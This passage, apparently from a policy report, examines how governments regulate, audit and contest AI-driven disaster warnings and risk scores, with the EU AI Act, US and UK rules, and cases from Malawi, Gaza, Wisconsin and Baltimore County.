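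The Shenzhen municipal government's *新媒体（APP）气象服务质量评价技术规范* sets out how to score phone apps on their weather service. It cites a 2023 survey in which over 70 per cent of the public got weather information from apps. Consistency of content makes up 35 per cent of an app's mark for routine service, and apps are marked separately on how well they pass on official warnings. If consistency means agreement with the official forecast, as seems likely, an app would lose marks for correcting an official error, which may be a side effect of having a single official voice.

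Chinese models may become harder for outside researchers to check. Yicai's *《气象数据管理办法》发布 11月1日起实施* (2026) reports that new rules on weather data took effect on 1 November 2026. The rules encourage wider use of the data in AI, but they also provide for a catalogue of important data and for security assessments, including for data that leaves the country. A foreign team might need some of that data to replay a Chinese forecast.

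Pan also describes risk-based supervision, under which disaster forecasting is a high-risk use that requires strict compliance, while an app for tourists is lightly regulated. The European Union also regulates AI by risk but has reached nearly the opposite conclusion about disaster forecasting.

### Licensing in Japan

Under Japan's Meteorological Service Act, a company needs permission from the Japan Meteorological Agency to run a forecasting business, and weather companies must employ certified forecasters who have passed a state examination. Only the agency may issue warnings, with narrow exceptions. A 2023 amendment opened flood and landslide forecasting to private companies, but they may give these forecasts only to customers who have received an explanation in advance, because a second forecast could confuse people during an evacuation.

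Japan requires a licence before the service starts, whereas China allows an algorithm to be filed after launch. Japan also holds a qualified person responsible. This made sense when forecasts came mostly from the forecaster's judgement, but a certified forecaster who approves a learned model's output cannot explain it any better than an English duty officer could. The examination tests knowledge of the atmosphere, and a licence for an AI forecasting business would also need to cover the model's record.

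The Japan Meteorological Agency's *AI時代における気象業務* (2026), prepared for a government advisory council in June, discusses how the agency should use advanced AI in its observations, analysis and public information, and how its data could support AI elsewhere. It also states that the agency has to take account of the risks.

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Systems it classes as high-risk carry the strictest duties short of a ban. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

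Suppose Sallowford were in the EU, and its fire service bought a system that ranks emergency calls during a flood. The provider would have to manage the risks, check the quality of the training and test data, write technical documentation and build the system so that it logs events automatically. It would also have to show that the system meets the requirements and register it in an EU database. The fire service would have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and register its use of the system. Before using the system, it would also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

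Residents significantly harmed by a decision based on the system would also gain the right to ask the fire service for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The answer might be, for example, that the system classed a call as not life-threatening and placed it 14th, and that the dispatcher accepted the ranking. The fire service could give that answer from good records, without an attribution map or any account of what the model's parameters were doing.

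Some of these duties are less demanding than they sound. Logs kept for the six-month minimum would have covered the 40 days USGS took to explain the false alert in Nevada, but not the almost two and a half years before Google published its figures for Türkiye. A flood agency that wants to help an inquiry should keep its logs for longer.

### Why most disaster forecasting falls outside the EU rules

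Under the EU AI Act, a system outside a regulated product is high-risk only if its use is listed in *Annex III*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The entry closest to disaster warning, point 5(d), covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical crews or set their priority, or triage emergency patients. Point 2 covers safety components, which protect people or property, in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Neither point mentions forecasts or public warnings.

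The European Commission's *Essential Services* applies point 5(d) to concrete examples, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* does the same for point 2.

| What the AI system does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies flood-prone areas, models how a wildfire may spread, or monitors weather and earthquakes | Not high-risk | It forecasts in general and has no link to dispatching crews |
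| Interprets flood or fire data before a likely emergency, to help decide where to place crews and equipment | On the list but exempt | The work is preparatory, and analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm it |
| Predicts a wildfire and triggers the dispatch of crews, or clearly recommends where staff should go | High-risk | It plays a decisive part in sending crews |
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk | It decides or influences who gets help first |
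| Links live water levels to the control of locks, to protect road traffic | High-risk | It directly protects people and infrastructure |
| Warns an electricity grid operator of a likely outage | Not high-risk | It only informs the operator and is one precaution among several |

The second and third rows describe very similar systems. Both help to place crews before or during a fire and leave the final decision to people. A supplier could move a product from one row to the other by calling its output "intelligence" instead of "recommendations", and the supplier also decides first whether the exemption applies.

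The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make this manoeuvre harder. Adding a person who approves the output does not exempt a system, though human involvement can help to show that its task is preparatory. If several linked systems together influence a decision, the guidelines treat them as one system. A river model that only supplies forecasts is outside the rules, but if Sallowford connected it to software that ranked streets for rescue, the whole arrangement could become high-risk because of this new use, even though the model would be no less accurate and no more opaque than before.

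Point 5(d) of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers messages from the public to the emergency services and the movements of the crews, but not messages from a government to its residents. A learned model that sent an evacuation alert to 1,212 phones in Sallowford, with no officer involved, would therefore apparently fall outside the high-risk duties, although software that recommended where to send two fire engines would be covered. A model that closes a storm barrier to protect homes does not clearly fall under point 2 either, since it supplies no water and controls no traffic.

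Many entries on the list concern decisions about particular people, such as how much risk someone crossing a border poses or whether someone is eligible for public benefits. The list therefore protects the subject of an individual alert far better than the residents of a flooded street. A drought forecast that triggered payments to a whole district would not assess anybody's eligibility, but a system that used the forecast to choose which households were paid might well be high-risk.

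Leaving forecasts out of the Act's high-risk duties is defensible. Outsiders can check a public flood warning far more easily than a welfare score. Small weather services would struggle with the paperwork, and a slow approval could keep a better model out of use during a dangerous season. These arguments are somewhat convincing against requiring an assessment designed around individual rights, but less so against requiring logs, which an agency needs for its own investigations anyway. The Act does not prevent a national government or a weather service from adopting the high-risk duties voluntarily.

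Whatever an alert's risk category, the organisation that publishes it may also have to disclose that its text is AI-generated. This duty applies to text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A flood message written by a language model and sent without review would probably need such a notice, which would cover only the wording and not the forecast behind it.

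### New dates and unfinished guidelines

The classifications in the table are not final, because the European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft and noted that it may update the examples. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the public could comment until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The page on critical infrastructure still referred to draft guidelines in September. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the guidelines. A fire service that relied on the exemption for preparatory tools would be wise to record its reasons.

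The EU also postponed the high-risk duties, which were to apply from August 2026, when it amended the Act that year. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, sets out the new timetable. The duties will apply to systems on the list, including those that dispatch emergency crews, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A listed system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A town that installs a call-ranking system in the summer of 2027 could therefore use it through three flood seasons before the duties apply.

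The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The Act describes goals such as adequate accuracy and oversight, and the standards are supposed to turn these into requirements engineers can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

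The amendment also narrowed the meaning of a safety component. Orrick explains that the component's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so tools used only for convenience or efficiency do not count. Systems whose failure would endanger people still count. The change probably makes little difference to a sensor that stops traffic on a flooded road, since its purpose is safety.

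### American rules on high-impact AI

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies the strictest requirements to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver.

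A warning affects safety more obviously than most government decisions do, so classification depends largely on whether a model is the "principal basis" for the warning. A hurricane forecaster who weighs DeepMind's track against several physics-based models and a consensus aid can reasonably argue that no single model is the principal basis for the forecast. The argument is weaker if the forecaster almost always follows the same model, and fails if the model sends the alert itself. An agency therefore needs evidence of what its forecasters do, which a log of their changes would provide. The American test could cover an automatic evacuation alert, which the EU's list apparently omits.

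Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses that identifies the high-impact ones. NOAA's entries appear in the inventory of its parent, the Department of Commerce. An earlier edition included a machine-learning model that produces a first guess for the national outlook on excessive rain, which forecasters then revise. The first guess is ordinary guidance, but the entry doesn't show how much forecasters usually change it, so a reader can't tell whether the outlook comes mainly from them or from the model.

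The inventory lets people outside government find out that a model exists, which helps a journalist or member of Congress who wants to request its record, but it does not contain the forecasts. The rules are also less durable than a statute, because a new administration can replace them. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the previous year.

### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, but central government departments and certain other public bodies that deliver services to the public must publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The requirement covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect or interact directly with the public. Each record identifies the tool's owner and supplier and describes its purpose, data and risks, and the part people play in the decision.

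This scope suits warning models better than the EU's list because it covers influence on a decision, whether or not the decision concerns an individual. A machine-learning river model that regularly affected English flood warnings would seem to qualify. However, the requirement rests on government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and there is no fine for a missing record.

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, where ministries, municipalities, water authorities and other bodies describe the algorithms they use. Entries typically cover the purpose, legal basis, data, risks and human role. Participation was voluntary at first, and the government has asked bodies to start with high-risk systems and algorithms that strongly affect people. Officials may register flood models late if they take "people" to mean identifiable individuals, an understandable reading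 because a scandal over childcare benefits did much to create demand for the register.

Neither register would show what a model predicted on a given night. An entry could still be very helpful before a disaster if it linked to the model's verification scores and stated who had approved the warning threshold. It should also give the date and version of the model, because without updates it could soon describe a system that no longer made the forecasts.

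### What to agree with a supplier

If no law requires a supplier to keep records or open its model to auditors, the agency can require both in the contract. Suppliers often object that details of the model are trade secrets, which may be fair, since a company that has spent heavily on training has good reason to keep its weights from competitors. But an auditor can examine the model in confidence, and much of what investigators need, such as inputs, outputs and version numbers, reveals little about how the company built it.

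Amsterdam's 2020 standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems separate these two kinds of information. The supplier must explain the system's purpose, main design choices and data in terms the city can use publicly. More technical material, such as source code, is available for an audit, and the supplier can insist on confidentiality.

For a warning model, the contract should cover at least the following.

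| Term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Notice of every change, and access to old versions | Nobody can replay the forecast that led to a warning |
| The agency owns the inputs, outputs and logs, in a format that other software can read | The supplier controls the evidence after a failure, and changing supplier destroys the record |
| A list of the periods and events in the training data | Testers may score the model on floods it has already seen |
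| Permission to publish scores and errors | A confidentiality clause keeps a poor record from the public |
| Access for auditors, courts and official inquiries | The supplier can refuse the people with the strongest reason to look |
| A deadline for reporting faults found anywhere the model is in use | One country learns of a defect and another keeps relying on it |
| Guaranteed service during disasters, with a tested fallback | The system fails when every customer needs it at once |

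Agencies can easily overlook whether they have permission to publish test results. Some software licences forbid customers from releasing them, and an agency that signed one could not tell the public its model's hit rate. The deadline for faults should apply to near misses as well as failures, because a model that nearly missed a flood in one valley may miss one in another.

Governments can draw on existing models for these terms. A companion American memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor, to secure their rights to data, and to stop vendors from training publicly available models on non-public government data without consent. In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the Commission has published model clauses in two versions, one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. A flood agency could choose the high-risk version even though the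 Act probably does not require it to. It would then have a contractual right to most of the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

An agency's bargaining power limits what it can require of a supplier. A large national agency can refuse to buy a model that it cannot audit. A small weather service that receives free forecasts from a technology company may have no contract to negotiate, and the company can change or withdraw the service at any time. Several small services could buy together, or a regional centre could negotiate for them. They can also run an openly licensed model such as ECMWF's. They would then hold the weights themselves and need no supplier's permission, but they would have no supplier to call if the model failed during a storm.

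## How an AI-generated alert can be challenged

A resident who thinks an alert is wrong needs a way to challenge it, because even a good contract that gives the agency the right to a model's records does little to help them. A challenge process has five parts: who may bring the challenge, on what grounds, with what evidence, by when, and who can change the result. A gap in one part can make the others useless. For example, someone who sees weeds wrapped around the Sallowford river gauge has good grounds and good evidence, but a false alert at night stays uncorrected unless an officer with the power to change it is available then.

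The answers also depend on when the challenge comes. For flood alerts in Sallowford, they might be:

| | Before any alert | While an alert is in force | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge | Residents, the council, any hydrologist | Anyone in the area or in sight of the river | Residents and businesses, including those who got no alert |
| Grounds | The threshold is too high, or the flood map is out of date | The gauge is broken, or the area is wrong | The agency had no good reason to warn, or to stay silent |
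| Evidence | The model's scores and a list of its training data | A photograph or a second gauge | The full record of that night |
| Deadline | Before the agency approves the model or threshold | Minutes | Months, but before the agency deletes its logs |
| Who can change the result | The head of flood warning | The duty officer | An inquiry, an ombudsman or a court |

Challenges are most effective when made early, because correcting a threshold improves every later alert that depends on it. However, the fewest people take part at this stage, since very few attend meetings about flood thresholds during, for example, a dry summer.

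### Research on contestable AI

Most research on contestable AI concerns decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or a benefit. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research and defines a contestable system as one that responds to human intervention throughout its life, from design to daily use. It recommends features such as explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. Allowing for challenges at the design stage matters most for fast hazards, because an earthquake alert is over before anyone can object to it.

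*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which included contestability. Respondents disagreed about what contestability required, but they tended to see it as a protection for individuals, much like an appeal against a human decision. An appeal suits a flag against a named student much better than a flood alert, which covers a whole street and expires before a panel could meet.

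*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) distinguishes laws that specify how a challenge works from laws that state a general right and leave the details to each organisation. For warnings, the law needs to set at least the deadlines, because a 30-day reply that would be prompt for a benefits claim would come too late for an evacuation.

Even a clear procedure may not satisfy the people who use it. In an experiment on automated social media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) offered people several kinds of appeal. None made the decisions seem fairer, or the system more accountable, than having no appeal. The experiment measured perceptions, not how many errors the appeals corrected, so an agency should also count how many challenges change an alert.

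### The drought that a model missed in Malawi

Malawi's government challenged a drought model in 2016 and won after a long delay. The model, Africa RiskView, belongs to African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency that sells drought insurance to governments. Africa RiskView uses rainfall data to estimate crop damage and the number of people affected. If the result passes an agreed level, ARC pays the government. Payment should be fast because nobody has to inspect the fields first.

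Malawi paid about $5 million for its drought insurance policy with African Risk Capacity (ARC). In April 2016 it declared a national emergency, and 6.7 million people were short of food, according to *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report by the development charity ActionAid. But ARC's model indicated that the drought had affected few people, so ARC decided that no payout was due. The government, whose own estimate was much higher, asked for a re-assessment, Middle East Insurance Review reports.

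African Risk Capacity (ARC) then checked which maize farmers were growing. Malawi's version of the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen. ARC found that more farmers than it had assumed had switched in recent years to maize that ripens in 90 days, and that the season's rainfall had been particularly bad for this faster crop.

A simplified, invented example shows how much a crop's growing time can matter. Suppose maize needs 3 mm of water a day, and a field gets 60 mm in each of the first three 30-day months and 150 mm in the fourth. Maize that grows for 120 days gets 330 of the 360 mm it needs, or 92 per cent. Maize that grows for 90 days gets 180 of the 270 mm it needs, or 67 per cent, because it ripens before the heavier rain in the fourth month. If the insurance pays out below 80 per cent, this rainfall triggers a payout only for the 90-day maize.

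After the crop was corrected, the model triggered a payout under a revised policy. ARC announced the payout of about $8 million on 14 November 2016, seven months after the emergency began. ARC would release the money only after approving the government's plan for spending it. EnviroNews Nigeria (2016) reported that this approval would probably come by the end of the month.

The final $8.1 million came to about $1.20 for each person short of food, or 46 cents after subtracting the premium. The delay reduced its value further. ARC has long promoted an estimate that a dollar spent early saves about $4.40 in later relief. By that estimate, $8.1 million paid too late to count as early help was worth less than $2 million paid on time. The true loss may have been smaller, because ARC sells the insurance and its estimate is an average over many droughts. The estimate also does not measure how many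 people went hungry because of the delay, which depended on what other aid reached them.

Malawi's challenge had strong grounds and good evidence, but the arrangements for who could bring it and who decided it were weaker. Only the government, as the policyholder, could ask for a re-assessment. The farmers, who knew what they had planted, could not. ARC judged the dispute even though it would have to pay if Malawi won. It decided against its own financial interest, but a policyholder should not have to rely on an insurer doing so.

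The best time to catch the error was before the season. Artemis, an insurance news site, notes that ARC customises the model to each country's conditions in close consultation with the government. Malawi's officials therefore had a chance to question the crop assumption before they paid the premium. A short survey of farmers could have shown whether the assumption was right, for far less than the delay cost.

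ARC concluded that the episode had confirmed that the model's technical engine was sound. ActionAid blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process. ARC may be right about the equations, but ActionAid's judgement is more relevant to a warning, because whether a family receives food depends just as much on the model's settings.

If an insurer adjusts its model after a bad season whenever a government complains, but never when it has paid too much, it will soon have to raise its premiums. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance which assumptions either of them may re-examine, and how. They could also test which assumptions affect the result most. GFDRR (2017), a World Bank facility for disaster risk, set out a method for changing one or more of Africa RiskView's inputs and measuring how much the output changes, and tried it on maize in Malawi. The results were preliminary,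 and the work began only in November 2016, after the dispute.

The insurance scheme continued. In August 2024, Malawi received $11.2 million for another drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024).

### Whether a learned model would have revealed its mistake

Africa RiskView was open to this challenge because it used an explicit number for the crop's growing time, which anyone could check by asking farmers. A model trained on past rainfall and harvests would contain no such number. If most of its training years came from when farmers grew the slower maize, it would have learned that good rain in the fourth month can rescue a harvest. It would probably have made the same mistake in 2016, and nobody could have found that mistake by reading the model's parameters.

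A learned model might also have avoided the mistake. If its inputs had included satellite measurements of how green the fields were, it could have recognised a failing crop without knowing which variety of maize it was. Learned models may therefore make some challenges unnecessary while making the remaining ones harder to argue.

A challenger could still test a learned model from outside by removing the late rain from the input and running the model again. If the predicted harvest fell sharply, the model would be treating the maize as a slow-maturing crop, and an agronomist who knew about the switch would see the problem. The challenger could also ask which years and crop varieties the training data covered. Both checks need access that a supplier may refuse, and they help only someone who already suspects that the model has the crop wrong.

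Malawi's officials began with the gap between the model's count of people affected and their own, and fieldwork later traced that gap to the crop. A contract could make such a gap sufficient grounds for a challenge, for example by requiring a re-assessment within 30 days whenever an independent survey finds more than twice the model's estimate of people in need. A government could use that right even if nobody could interpret the model.

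### How the Famine Review Committee tests a classification

Famine analysts have a standing procedure for disputes of this kind. Most aid agencies use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (famine). An area is in famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from disease made worse by it. In each country, a technical working group of analysts applies these criteria.

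A famine classification goes to the Famine Review Committee. NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* describes it as a panel of up to seven independent experts, established in 2014, that convenes only when needed. According to IPC (2025), a review can start when the country's working group concludes that at least one area is in famine, when its members fail to agree, when the IPC's global support unit has concerns, or when a partner organisation formally asks for one. Disagreement is therefore enough to start a review, and nobody has to prove an error first.

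The IPC Famine Review Committee examines the data and analyses behind the classification and decides whether they are credible and whether they justify it. The committee's *IPC South Sudan Famine Review* (2020) includes a table comparing the working group's result for each area with the committee's, so readers can see what the review changed and where the committee declined to judge. For example, the working group had put Pibor County in Phase 4, Emergency. The committee used additional evidence to classify the western part separately, as "famine likely", and gave no classification for the eastern part because the evidence there was too limited.

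"Famine likely" is useful because war and isolation often prevent surveys. Devex explains that the category applies when famine conditions are very probably present but missing data prevent full confirmation. Without it, the committee would have to either say nothing or claim a certainty it did not have.

People who are going hungry cannot start a review and must rely on an organisation that can. The NYC Food Policy Center argues that the public should know who the committee's members are, so that it is clear who is responsible for such serious decisions. The committee also cannot compel anyone to act. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* explains that the government concerned and UN agencies usually make a famine declaration together.

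This procedure does not depend on how the first analysis was made, so the committee could examine a famine forecast from a machine-learning model in the same way, provided it had the underlying data and could compare the forecast with surveys.

### The withdrawn famine alert for northern Gaza

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US aid agency USAID funded, follows the IPC's rules. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) states that the network does not declare famine without the committee's review. In December 2024, an alert from its analysts was challenged in a different way, through government pressure. The case involved no learned model, but a government could put the same pressure on an agency that uses one.

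An Israeli military operation had severely restricted food supplies in northern Gaza since early October. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) will likely occur in North Gaza* (2024) estimated that 75,000 to 95,000 people were cut off there in early November. FEWS NET had been warning about the area for some time when it issued a stronger alert on 23 December. It projected that deaths from starvation and disease would most likely pass two per 10,000 people a day between January and March if the food supply remained cut off. Israel Hayom's *US ambassador Lew slams agency's Gaza famine report* (2024) quotes the projection.

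The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the data outdated and inaccurate and the alert irresponsible. The alert assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained in the area, while Lew put the civilian population at 7,000 to 15,000, according to The Palestine Chronicle (2024). The alert was taken down that night, according to Jewish Insider's *USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism* (2024), and USAID confirmed that it had asked for this. A direct link to the alert still worked on Thursday, according to PBS's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

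In its defence, USAID said it had reviewed the alert before publication, found discrepancies in the population estimates and other data, and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the prediction, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aid Groups Express Concern as US Says it Pushed Retraction*. USAID said FEWS NET resolved none of these concerns. Kenneth Roth, a human rights expert, replied that a government-funded famine network exists to provide assessments free of political considerations, and that the withdrawal defeated this purpose (Common Dreams). FEWS NET promised on its website to release a new version with updated data in January, according to Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US-backed Gaza famine report draws anger, scrutiny* (2024).

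Lew had raised a legitimate factual question. The famine threshold is a rate, so it means 14 deaths a day among 70,000 people and two a day among 10,000. But the same few lorries of food provide seven times as much per person among 10,000 people, which could keep the death rate below the threshold. FEWS NET had already partly answered this by stating that its assessment held even if only 10,000 people remained, and most of Lew's own population range lies above that number. The dispute therefore depended largely on whether FEWS NET's calculation for 10,000 people was correct, which a reviewer could have checked.

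| | Malawi, 2016 | Famine Review Committee | Northern Gaza, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | The insured government | A working group, the IPC's support unit or a partner | An ambassador and the funder, both from one government |
| The disputed fact | How many people the drought affected | Whether the evidence meets the criteria | How many people remained |
| What tested it | Fieldwork on crops | Experts re-examined the data | A review promised for later |
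| What happened in the meantime | No payout | No famine classification | No alert among the network's current updates |
| Who decided | The insurer | Independent experts | The network, at its funder's request |

Objectors in both Malawi and Gaza had an interest in the outcome, so self-interest cannot distinguish review from political pressure. Malawi's government wanted money, and ARC reconsidered amid what ActionAid calls an uproar. But that pressure led to fieldwork that could have gone against the government. If it had found mostly slow-growing maize, the corrected model might still have shown no payout. In Gaza, the objectors got the result they wanted first, and testing was left for later.

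An agency can protect itself by settling the procedure before a dispute begins. It should require objectors to state the disputed fact and their evidence in writing, and it should publish the objection with its reply. Someone whom neither side employs or funds should then decide by a fixed date. Under these rules, a funder may comment before publication, since it may know something the analysts do not, as long as it cannot order the result. FEWS NET is an IPC partner and could have asked for a committee review.

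The best argument for the withdrawal is that a wrong population figure could mislead relief planners and damage trust in later alerts. A prominent note on the alert would have removed most of that risk while leaving the warning in place. The committee's confirmation of famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025 does not settle whether the December projection was right, because it concerned a different area months later, after a ceasefire had begun and collapsed.

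### Wisconsin's dropout scores

People can challenge an alert about themselves only if they know about it. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin used a machine-learning model, the Dropout Early Warning System, to score students in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15. It used more than 40 facts about each student, including race, test scores, attendance and discipline. Twice a year, schools received a list with a green, yellow or red label next to each student's name. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) was written by Black students from the state who first heard of the system in their third year of high school, when they were already past the grades that the state scored.

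The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction built a system that scored students from 0 to 100. It explains that a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of very similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. Students could dispute errors in their attendance records, but they had almost no way to dispute how closely they resembled earlier students. The only decisive evidence against a low score was graduating on time, which came years too late to help the student.

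The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that the state's system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. An internal state analysis had found that the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data from the state's early warning system and found that it sorted students accurately by risk. Even with accurate scores, most students labelled red may still graduate. If the label goes to students with about a 75 per cent chance of graduating, about three in four of them will. A teacher who sees only the colour can easily mistake it for a prediction that the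 student will not graduate.

The system's scores were accurate but apparently did little good. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the system might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argue that directing help by school and district would have worked about as well as scoring individuals, because dropping out depends heavily on a student's surroundings. This argument is a more fundamental challenge than a dispute about one score, because it implies that the state may not have needed to label individual children at all.

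Schools may have had little idea what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave them no specific guidance on acting on a score and did not systematically record what help students received. So even the state could not properly test its claim that the predictions helped keep students in school.

The successful challenge came from the journalist Todd Feathers, who used a records request to obtain documents about the model, which MuckRock's *Agency predictive model documentation* (2021) preserves. The Markup published its investigation in April 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from 12 October that year, after the system had been scoring children for about a decade. The department's letter to schools (2023) calls this a pause to explore tools that meet current needs and does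 not mention bias, so it is unclear what part the investigation played in the decision.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Armed police responded to a wrong alert about a student in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though officials had corrected it within two minutes. The county's public schools use software from Omnilert to search their camera images for guns. Omnilert staff check what the software flags and forward some alerts to the schools' safety office, where trained staff either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it. Principals also receive the messages, but only for information.

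On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative look at it and cancel it |
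| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a crisp packet.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and, in a report that The Baltimore Banner quotes at length, found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could hide the message saying the alert had been cancelled, and the principal noticed that message only after speaking to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school system told the investigators that principals had been trained in person, but it produced no attendance records.

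The inspector also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the packet alone, and found no racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white. Inspecting the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns a human decision made after the alert.

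Allen had no chance to challenge the alert before the police arrived. Officers later showed him the image, and he disagreed that it looked like a gun. Omnilert would not share the image with the press, according to *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025). The superintendent and Omnilert said the system had worked as designed. The alert and its review did work as designed, but the design also allowed a cancelled alert to keep circulating.

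Four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports their allegation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". According to the complaint, the software estimated a 90 per cent chance of a gun, and more than 99 per cent of alerts in the county were false.

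*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares the second claim with the inspector's figures. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police, so fewer than four in every 10,000 flagged objects justified such a call. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects worth a second look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. But the number of needless calls matters more to the people an armed response would affect than whether the software's mistakes were understandable.

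The challenge failed because the correction was not linked to the alert. The Common Alerting Protocol links each cancellation to the message it withdraws, but the principal sent a screenshot without such a link. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that cancellations enter the police dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers confirm an alert is still active before they send officers. It would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

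These proposals would do more than the annual retraining the schools first announced, because a tired principal who forgets the training still cannot bypass a check built into the dispatch system. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector's further reason, that the schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved. The police therefore need to be able to see its status for themselves.

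### When to act first and review afterwards

The most serious objection to challenges is that they take time, and people can die while officials reconsider. Lost time can be weighed against prevented mistakes in much the same way as the cost-loss rule weighs the cost of acting. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *H* the harm of acting on a false one, *f* the share of false alerts that a review catches, and *D* the extra harm that the review causes when the alert is right, either by delaying it or by wrongly stopping it. Reviewing first is better when

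(1 − *p*) × *f* × *H* > *p* × *D*

On the imaginary river, 15 of 40 warnings were right, so *p* is 0.375. If a ten-minute review catches half of the false alarms, the review is worthwhile only when *D* is less than about 0.83 times *H*. Losing ten minutes of a 30-minute flood warning is probably much worse than an unnecessary move upstairs, so the agency should warn first and correct the alert afterwards.

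In Baltimore County, fewer than 1 per cent of forwarded alerts needed the police. If 1 per cent of alerts are real (*p* = 0.01) and a review catches 90 per cent of the false ones, reviewing first is better unless the harm of delaying the response to a real shooting (*D*) is more than about 89 times the harm of an armed search after a false alert (*H*). *H* is large because there is some chance that an officer shoots a child during the search. But a two-minute delay in a real school shooting can also lead to several deaths, and reasonable people may disagree about the ratio. Officers could avoid much of this trade-off by setting off at once and drawing their guns only after the safety office has confirmed the alert.

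Many alerts allow a similar first step that is useful if the alert is right and easy to reverse if it is wrong.

| Time available | False alarm does limited harm | False alarm does grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Earthquake alert to phones: send it, then review the rules | Emergency shutdown of a chemical plant: test the rules in advance and require two sensors |
| Minutes to hours | Flash-flood alert: send it, then correct or cancel it | Armed police at a school: send officers, but confirm before they confront anyone |
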